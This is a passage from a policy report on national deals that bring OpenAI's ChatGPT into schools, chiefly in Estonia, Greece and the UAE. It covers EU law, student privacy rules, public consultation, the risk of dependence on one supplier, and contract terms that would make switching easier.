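| GDPR | Have a legal basis, sign a contract, assess risks, inform students, report breaches | Follow the school's instructions, secure the data, tell the school about breaches | May 2018 |
| AI Act: banned uses | Don't use AI to infer students' emotions, for example from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons | Don't supply it for that purpose | February 2025 |
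| AI Act: general-purpose models | None | Document the model and, for the most powerful ones, assess and reduce serious risks | August 2025 |
| AI Act: transparency | Disclose deepfakes | Make clear to users that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, provide human oversight, keep records | Manage risks, test and document the system | Originally August 2026, with a planned delay to December 2027 |

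The planned delay is part of the AI Omnibus, a package to simplify the AI Act that Manchester Metropolitan University dates to May 2026. With the delay, a school could start using AI to help grade students well before the act's strictest protections apply. The GDPR covers part of the gap because it generally prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. According to Estonia's memorandum, schools may not base grades solely on an AI application's output unless a specific law allows it.

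OpenAI was the first American AI developer to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to its January paper. Signing helps a company show that it meets its duties as the maker of a model, but doesn't cover what a school does with the model or what another organization builds on it. A ministry or foundation that offers its own application can legally become the supplier. Estonia's tutor probably falls outside the high-risk rules while it only asks questions, but they could apply if it began to assess students and used the results to choose their next lessons.

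### Greece's rules of May 2026

Greece has the most detailed classroom rules of the program's first members. The ministers of education and digital governance issued them in a joint decision published in the government gazette on 12 May 2026. The rules apply to in-person and online lessons at all public secondary schools, according to Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training.

Using AI is voluntary for students and teachers, and it may not affect students' grades or teachers' evaluations. A teacher must supervise its use. Protothema's *Greece introduces, for the first time, a comprehensive framework* (2026) lists the main requirements:

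- **Before use:** A data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks to people's privacy and how to reduce them, must come before any AI system is introduced.
- **During use:** Nobody may enter full names, photographs, voice samples, grades, health data or anything else that could identify a student or teacher.
- **Exams and homework:** Students may not use AI in tests unless the teacher has explicitly allowed it, or hand in work that AI has largely produced.
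- **Bans:** Schools may not profile students or teachers, process data on their personality or behavior, or leave an evaluation entirely to a machine.
- **Problems:** Systems must log how they process data, and teachers' training includes how to manage incidents. Each school's AI coordinator is the contact for questions about security and privacy.

The impact assessment is the most useful of these, because it makes someone look for problems before students encounter them. The limits on what people may enter are harder to enforce. A student may name a classmate in an essay without thinking, and a teacher with 25 students can't read every prompt.

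The bans also conflict with some of what OpenAI offers. The company promotes the program as a way to "personalize learning", which is difficult without keeping a record of what each student finds hard. The ban on voice samples seems to rule out spoken practice with a chatbot, an obvious use in language lessons that Singapore is exploring. The ban on behavioral data might also prevent a study like Estonia's, which tracks students' persistence through their conversations. Greece has chosen stronger privacy over a more capable tutor, which is defensible given how little evidence there is that personalization improves learning.

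The timing of Greece's rules is less impressive. According to Digital Watch's *Greece accelerates AI training for teachers*, Greece was already training teachers to use a custom version of ChatGPT in November 2025 and planned a wider rollout for January. The rules came four months after that date. Estonia, by contrast, kept its app from most students until the law was ready.

### Safeguards in the other members

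The United Arab Emirates has set the clearest age limit. In February 2026 its education ministry prohibited students under 13 from using generative AI and banned it in exams, according to Education Middle East's *UAE issues new AI guidelines for schools, use for under-13 students* (2026). The age limit matches OpenAI's minimum for ChatGPT. The ministry has approved ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude for schools, on conditions that include not relying solely on their output (SceneNow's *Four AI Platforms Approved for Use in UAE Schools*).

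| | Estonia | Greece | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the rules | Act of parliament | Joint ministerial decision | Ministry guidance |
| Who they cover | Basic and upper secondary schools | Public secondary schools | Schools, with no generative AI for under-13s |
| Profiling | Allowed without significant harm | Banned | – |
| Grading by AI alone | Not allowed | Banned | – |
| AI in exams | – | Only if the teacher allows it | Banned |

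A dash means that there is no known rule, so it doesn't prove that a country has none.

Italy and Slovakia also come under the GDPR and the AI Act, so their students have a minimum of protection whatever their ministries do. Members outside the EU rely on national law and their contracts with OpenAI. Announcements from Jordan, Armenia and Trinidad and Tobago focus on who will get the tools and give much less detail on how long the data is kept or who can read it. This matters most in Jordan, which has the largest known number of student accounts. Kazakhstan's risk is smaller for now because its licenses go to educators, although a teacher can still paste a student's essay or medical note into ChatGPT.

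### Did students and parents have a say?

Andra Siibak, a professor of media studies at the University of Tartu, argues that public debate about AI in schools focuses on adults' opinions and much more rarely includes children's. In *Tehisintellekt hariduses*, Siibak (2026) sees the rush to adopt AI as another example of technological solutionism, the belief that technology can fix complicated social problems.

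The way Estonia made its law supports the complaint about consultation. A national union of student councils attended the committee's hearing on the wider bill. But for the sessions on AI and personal data, the memorandum lists officials, the inspectorate, AI Leap and a body representing education technology companies, and no student or parent groups. AI Leap held its discussions with students in the spring of 2026, too late to affect the rules on their data.

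In Greece, 22 civil society organizations and experts made a similar objection in March 2026, complaining that teachers, parents and students were largely uninformed and absent from the consultation, according to Manchester Metropolitan University. Teachers and pupils had also voiced concern about the long-term effects of the ChatGPT pilot. The May decision partly addresses these objections by making AI use voluntary and requiring every school to hold at least one information session a year for students and parents. But parents learn at these sessions what the school has already decided, and a student may not feel free to refuse ChatGPT if the whole class is using it.

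Objections from privacy regulators have had more effect. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month, partly because OpenAI had no check to keep out young children. The authority let the service return after OpenAI began asking Italian users to confirm their age and gave Europeans a way to object to training on their data. In Estonia, the inspectorate's objection delayed the student app until parliament had written rules for it.

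## Do member countries become dependent on OpenAI?

Most members could probably still leave OpenAI without much difficulty, because they have used its products in schools for little more than a year, and some for only a few months. But leaving could become harder with time. A ministry that prefers another supplier might stay with OpenAI because switching would cost too much or disrupt too many lessons.

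This kind of dependence is called lock-in, and it doesn't require a monopoly. In *Estonia’s education system in the winds of technological and legal change*, Kikkas and Saadjärv (2026) warn of a collective form, in which so many people adopt a product that alternatives become too costly to pursue. A national school program can create this quickly, since one decision may bring in every school. Riin Saadjärv heads education technology at Estonia's education ministry, which helped bring OpenAI into the country's schools.

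### Four ways dependence could grow

The simplest risk of dependence is a higher price. Slovakia's 20,000 ChatGPT Edu licenses cost about €1.57 million a year. Suppose a rival offered the same price, but retraining staff and moving materials would cost €600,000. Under a three-year contract, OpenAI could charge almost €200,000 a year more, or about €10 per license, and still be cheaper. The €600,000 is only an illustration, but any switching cost gives the current supplier some room to raise its price. Kikkas and Saadjärv regard large academic discounts as one way for companies to get into this position.

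Dependence can also reduce quality. Microsoft Office had no Estonian version for many years, and Microsoft introduced one only after a strong free alternative, OpenOffice.org, appeared.

Switching away from OpenAI would also mean retraining teachers and rebuilding tools. An ordinary chatbot is fairly easy to replace, because a prompt written for ChatGPT will usually work in Gemini. Custom GPTs are harder to move, as is school software that sends requests to OpenAI's models. Teachers also have limited patience for new programs. ERR News' *Estonian schools and teachers drowned in reforms with no workload relief* reports that Estonian ministers and officials keep launching initiatives without cutting existing burdens. *OpenAI's 'Education for Countries' Proposes to Build the New AI Learning Stack* (Rasmus, 2026) adds that countries may find it harder to switch if their AI credentials and teaching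 examples are also based on one company's products.

A foreign company could also influence values, language and what students learn. Some problems are easy to fix. Visak told GovInsider that a chatbot in Estonia should direct a student in danger to the emergency number 112, not the American 911. Others are harder to notice, such as a chatbot explaining Estonian history from an outsider's point of view, or an update changing how it discusses a sensitive subject. Language is a particular concern because Estonian has about a million speakers. President Karis told Euronews that young people would switch to English if AI didn't work well in Estonian. *The Digital Rescue Operation of the Estonian Language* (Nisu and Vare, 2026) argues that the language's future depends partly on its presence in digital technology, but that legal uncertainty, especially over copyright, limits the texts available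 for training.

Finally, OpenAI helps produce the evidence on its own product. Rasmus calls the company a "co-author of the empirical story about AI and learning", which ministries will use to justify their spending. This would be a problem even if every study were honest, because a country needs its own data to decide whether to keep using OpenAI.

In Estonia, the neuroscientist Jaan Aru said researchers could not randomly assign schools to use the app or go without it, for political and ethical reasons, according to minutes from the Estonian Academy of Sciences (Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia, 2025). Researchers therefore planned to rely partly on students' conversations with the app. The academy's AI commission recommended collecting, storing and analyzing such data in Estonia, but nobody had yet settled who could legally hold it. Members feared the data would be deleted before Estonia had saved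 a copy.

### The University of Tartu's risk assessment

The AI Leap Foundation commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess the risks of its program. The assessment ran from 22 January to 30 June 2026, according to TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment*. Students got the app in January, so the findings could improve the program but came too late to inform the decision to launch it.

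Margit Sutrop led the work with Katrin Laas-Mikko, an AI ethics specialist. Sutrop was the member of parliament who had asked whether lawmakers could see the foundation's contract with OpenAI. The team also included the security and privacy researchers Dan Bogdanov and Liina Kamm, the media scholar Andra Siibak, and Henrik Trasberg of the European Commission's AI Office. They studied documents, interviewed people involved in AI Leap, and assessed the causes and consequences of each risk. For each risk, they listed existing and additional safeguards and who should put them in place.

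They identified twelve risks:

| Area | Risks |
|---|---|
| Education | The program doesn't serve the goals of Estonian education; honest assessment suffers; the relationship between teachers and students weakens; teachers become overloaded; schools lack the means to meet their legal duties |
| Society | The app neglects Estonian language and culture; an outside supplier's values conflict with Estonia's; students treat AI as human and withdraw from other people |
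| Technology and governance | Data leaks or someone misuses it; a supplier raises its price; the service fails; a domestic system turns out to be worse or less secure than a foreign one |

The risks in the assessment are scenarios, not predictions. The last one matters most for the debate about dependence, because replacing OpenAI with an Estonian system might protect the country from price increases, but students could end up with a weaker tutor or less secure data.

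Member countries do risk becoming dependent on OpenAI. In November 2026, Estonia's justice and digital ministry reviewed popular AI applications and put Bürokratt, the state's own network of chatbots, on its yellow list, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений. Bürokratt получил желтую отметку* (2026). Bürokratt did better than the three applications the ministry told people to avoid, but state ownership didn't guarantee it a clean report.

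The assessment concludes that AI could significantly strengthen Estonian education if educational goals guide the technology. Its first recommendation is to judge the app by whether it supports deep learning, students' all-round development, teachers' professionalism and the country's educational values. It also calls for regular reassessment, and for the foundation, schools, the state, researchers, suppliers and families to share responsibility for reducing the risks. Sharing responsibility is sensible, but schools can do little about OpenAI's prices, so the state or the foundation has to address those in the contract.

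### What do OpenAI and the United States gain?

OpenAI needs customers abroad to help pay for its investments, and schools are a good place to find future ones. A student who uses ChatGPT for three years may well choose it at work. OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason for the program, but the same incentive has long led software companies to offer discounts to schools.

The American government's interest is mainly strategic. Axios reported in May 2025 that OpenAI had designed OpenAI for Countries to fit the Trump administration's aim of winning the AI race, and had argued that expanding abroad would help the United States counter China's influence. The US government's AI export program has since given American companies help selling AI abroad.

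Because of these interests, OpenAI and the US government could count the program as a success if many countries adopted American AI, even if students learned no more. The interests don't make ChatGPT a worse tutor. The US government also controls exports of the technology, so a member that fell out with the United States could in principle lose access, though none is known to have done so.

The rivalry with China can also help members. Axios noted that countries choosing between American and Chinese systems would care how far OpenAI was willing to customize ChatGPT. A small country that OpenAI wants as a showcase may therefore get more from the company than its size would suggest.

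### The case for joining

Supporters of national agreements argue that students already depend on these companies. In his introduction to an e-Governance Academy podcast with Visak, Federico Plantera wrote that schools and students had to learn about computers together in the 1990s, but that this time students have moved ahead of the schools. In *A technorealistic approach to AI literacy in Estonian schools*, Markeviciute (2026) considers it impossible to keep young people away from AI and praises Estonia for guiding them instead. Visak told GovInsider that if the government didn't steer the use of AI, the market and private companies would.

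Supporters also point out that small states have few alternatives. Karis told Euronews that Estonia couldn't build its own AI systems and was "taking advantage" of what others had developed. Saadjärv told The Innovator's *Estonia’s AI Leap* that the ministry had begun negotiations with the French company Mistral, but that Mistral's product couldn't yet do what Estonia wanted. The ministry remained willing to negotiate with any European supplier that met its criteria.

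A national agreement can also give a ministry influence that individual users lack. Under Estonia's AI Leap program, OpenAI and Google had to agree not to train their models on student data and to store the program's data in agreed locations. Individual users can opt out of training, even with free accounts, but Estonia also got a student app designed with its own researchers.

This third argument is the strongest, though Estonia's experience may make it look stronger than it is. Estonia was the first government to deploy ChatGPT Edu, so OpenAI had an unusually good reason to accommodate it. Countries that join later may get a more standard product. An agreement also covers only the school's version. Most Estonian students don't use that version in a given month, so the ministry has little influence over the AI they use most.

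### How exposed are the members?

Markeviciute says the worst thing an education ministry could do is buy premium licenses for a single tool without giving teachers continuing support. She recommends Estonia's mix of tools as a better model. Estonia's teachers get both ChatGPT and Gemini. In October 2025 the plan was to let students choose between the two as well, but the AI Leap app they received in January runs on ChatGPT Edu. If OpenAI's service failed for a day, teachers could switch to Gemini, but students would lose the app.

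Estonia has some protection, because much of what makes the app distinctive comes from outside OpenAI. Estonian psychologists wrote its 19 criteria. Visak's plan for the pilot year included developing a "master prompt" (the model's standing instructions) and testing adapted models before choosing one. If the contract lets it keep those instructions, AI Leap could give them to another company's model and use the criteria to check whether that model behaves as well.

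Sharing costs with companies gives less protection, because the donations don't make OpenAI easier to replace. According to Markeviciute, the leading partners each contribute €25,000, €50,000 or more than €100,000. Losing a €100,000 donor would remove only 2.5% of a €4 million budget. But if several donors stopped contributing, the state would have to pay more for a service that schools had come to expect.

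The other members differ a lot:

| Member | What limits dependence | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Teachers also have Gemini; Estonian experts set the app's criteria | The student app runs on ChatGPT Edu |
| Singapore | The government builds its own tools and works with several suppliers | Tools built with OpenAI's support may be hard to move |
| Slovakia | The first licenses lasted one year; school teachers can choose from four tools | Trainee teachers started with ChatGPT Edu alone |
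| Jordan | Siraj is a national product based on official textbooks | OpenAI is helping to develop it |
| Kazakhstan | The memorandum covers three years | One product serves 165,000 educators, and one sponsor pays |

Kazakhstan looks the most at risk of becoming dependent on OpenAI. If Freedom Holding stops paying after three years, the government will have to find the money or take the tool away from teachers who may have built their lessons around it. Singapore is probably the least at risk, since it has engineers who can replace one supplier's model with another's. Slovakia has reduced its risk by going from one product to four.

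Many schools depended on technology companies before they had ChatGPT. Pedaste (2026) calls lock-in widespread in Estonian education, with Microsoft dominant at the University of Tartu and Google at Tallinn University. In a 2024 survey by Kikkas and Saadjärv, 62% of school technology specialists worked in schools that used Google for Education. Adding Gemini makes these schools less dependent on OpenAI but more dependent on Google, which already holds their documents and email. The Dutch education ministry also commissioned a study of schools' reliance on Google and Microsoft, according to Dialogic's *Dependency on big tech in education* (2026).

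### Would another supplier be better?

OpenAI's rivals have made similar agreements. In November 2025 Microsoft announced AI tools and training for more than 200,000 students and educators in the United Arab Emirates, which joined OpenAI's program two months later. Also in November, Anthropic announced a national pilot that would give hundreds of teachers in Iceland access to its chatbot, Claude. In December xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that it would bring its chatbot, Grok, to more than a million students in El Salvador over two years, the largest of these projects.

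Iceland's approach is the easiest to reverse, because a pilot with a few hundred teachers leaves most schools unchanged. El Salvador's carries the most risk because it ties a whole school system to one supplier, whose chatbot had published antisemitic posts on X five months earlier.

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are all funding AI training by the American Federation of Teachers, a US union that aims to reach about 400,000 teachers in five years. Digital Watch's *Tech giants fund teacher AI training amid classroom chatbot push* reports that Microsoft is giving $12.5 million, OpenAI $8 million plus $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000. This deal is with a union, not a government, but a ministry could also train teachers on several companies' tools. Changing suppliers would then be much less disruptive for teachers, because they would already know more than one chatbot.

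Competition like this should hold down prices, as long as countries can credibly threaten to leave. It does less to protect their sovereignty, because Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI are American too.

Open-weight models offer more independence. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so a country can download a model and run it on its own computers. The developer can't then raise the price of that copy or switch it off. But the country has to provide the computers, staff and safety testing itself, so the Tartu assessment's warning about weak domestic systems applies here.

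Estonian researchers are already adapting such models. Kairit Sirts of the University of Tartu told the Academy of Sciences that her group had further trained existing models such as Meta's Llama 3. Estonian made up only 25–30% of the added material, and the rest was English and computer code, partly to preserve the model's ability to reason. She said in October 2025 that closed commercial models were still considerably better than open ones, and both kinds have improved since.

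Some of the best-known open models are Chinese, which raises concerns about privacy and censorship. In November 2026 Estonia's justice and digital minister, Liisa-Ly Pakosta, urged households and businesses to avoid DeepSeek and the chat portal for Alibaba's Qwen model (Teige, 2026, *Estonia Warns Families About DeepSeek*). A school that used Qwen's portal would send students' messages to an outside service. If Estonia ran a downloaded copy of Qwen on its own computers, the messages could stay in the country, though the model might still reflect Chinese censorship.

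A small country can gain some independence without building a frontier model. In TalTech's *AI at the gates* (2025), the engineering professor Tauno Otto argues that a small state can gain autonomy in software by using EU resources. Singapore has funded SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages, and the United Arab Emirates has published its Falcon models. A ministry could use ChatGPT for difficult work and keep a local model for sensitive tasks and as a backup. This would cost more than using one supplier, but the ministry would have an alternative when its ChatGPT contract came up for renewal.

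### Why Estonia may be hard to copy

Estonia's safeguards depended on people who knew enough about learning to challenge a chatbot's design. *Education Futures in the Making* (Bardone and Forsler, 2026) examines how AI Leap brought those people together, based on interviews with twelve people involved in it, including officials, researchers, consultants and school leaders.

Researchers found that the expert group formed quickly and largely through existing contacts. The government had announced a September start, and one participant said there was no time to organize gatherings where everyone could speak. Another compared public policy to a mushroom that seems to appear overnight but grows from a large underground network. The program also took its structure as a foundation, and some of its people, from Tiger Leap.

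Entrepreneurs had shaped earlier Estonian education projects, but researchers with backgrounds in psychology and neuroscience dominated this group. Some saw their role as balancing the country's usual optimism about technology. This probably helps explain why Estonia asked for an app that questions students instead of simply answering them. Bardone and Forsler also see a drawback, because the group favored measurable, cognitive ideas of learning and gave less attention to relationships and the situations in which people learn.

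In *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?*, an October 2026 Education Technology Society podcast, Bardone discussed why other countries might struggle to replicate the program. His paper with Forsler gives several likely reasons. Estonia is small, so the relevant people often know one another and reforms meet relatively little bureaucratic resistance. It rebuilt its state systems after independence from the Soviet Union, and the success of Tiger Leap made a second national program easier to accept.

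A larger country couldn't easily recruit its experts through personal contacts, and probably shouldn't, because that would leave out people without connections. It would need an open selection process, which takes longer. Without a group of experts, a ministry may rely on OpenAI for advice about OpenAI's own product, and this dependence can begin before the ministry buys any licenses.

The findings are preliminary and come from interviews with twelve people, who can describe how the program formed but not whether it was the best possible one. The findings do suggest that a country copying Estonia's contract or app would copy only part of what Estonia did.

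### Which contract terms would reduce lock-in?

Estonia's known terms on training and data storage protect students' privacy, but they don't make it easier to leave. For that, a ministry would need terms such as these:

- **A limit on price increases.** The contract should set a maximum price for at least one or two renewals, so that the first year's discount doesn't become bait.
- **The right to use other suppliers.** The ministry should be free to offer rival tools and, if it has its own app, to change the model behind it.
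- **Ownership of local work.** Instructions, test questions, teaching materials and software written for the country should belong to the ministry or its schools.
- **Usable exports.** Schools should be able to download materials and any records they may lawfully keep in a format that other software can read.
- **A transition period.** The service should continue for several months after either side ends the contract, preferably until the end of a school year.
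- **Notice of model changes.** The supplier should warn the ministry before replacing a model, so that experts can test the new one in the local language.
- **Independent evidence.** The contract should guarantee the independent evaluations that OpenAI itself recommends.

Member countries in the EU have some legal protection against this dependence. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch to a competitor. It probably covers a service like ChatGPT Edu, but schools that switched would still have to retrain teachers and rebuild their custom GPTs for another chatbot. Member countries outside the EU have to negotiate even the basic right to switch.

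A ministry also needs to test its exit terms. It could ask a few schools to use a rival's tool for a month each year and record what broke, how long teachers needed to adapt and which materials they couldn't move. This would cost little and help the ministry estimate the cost of a real switch before it had to agree to the next price.
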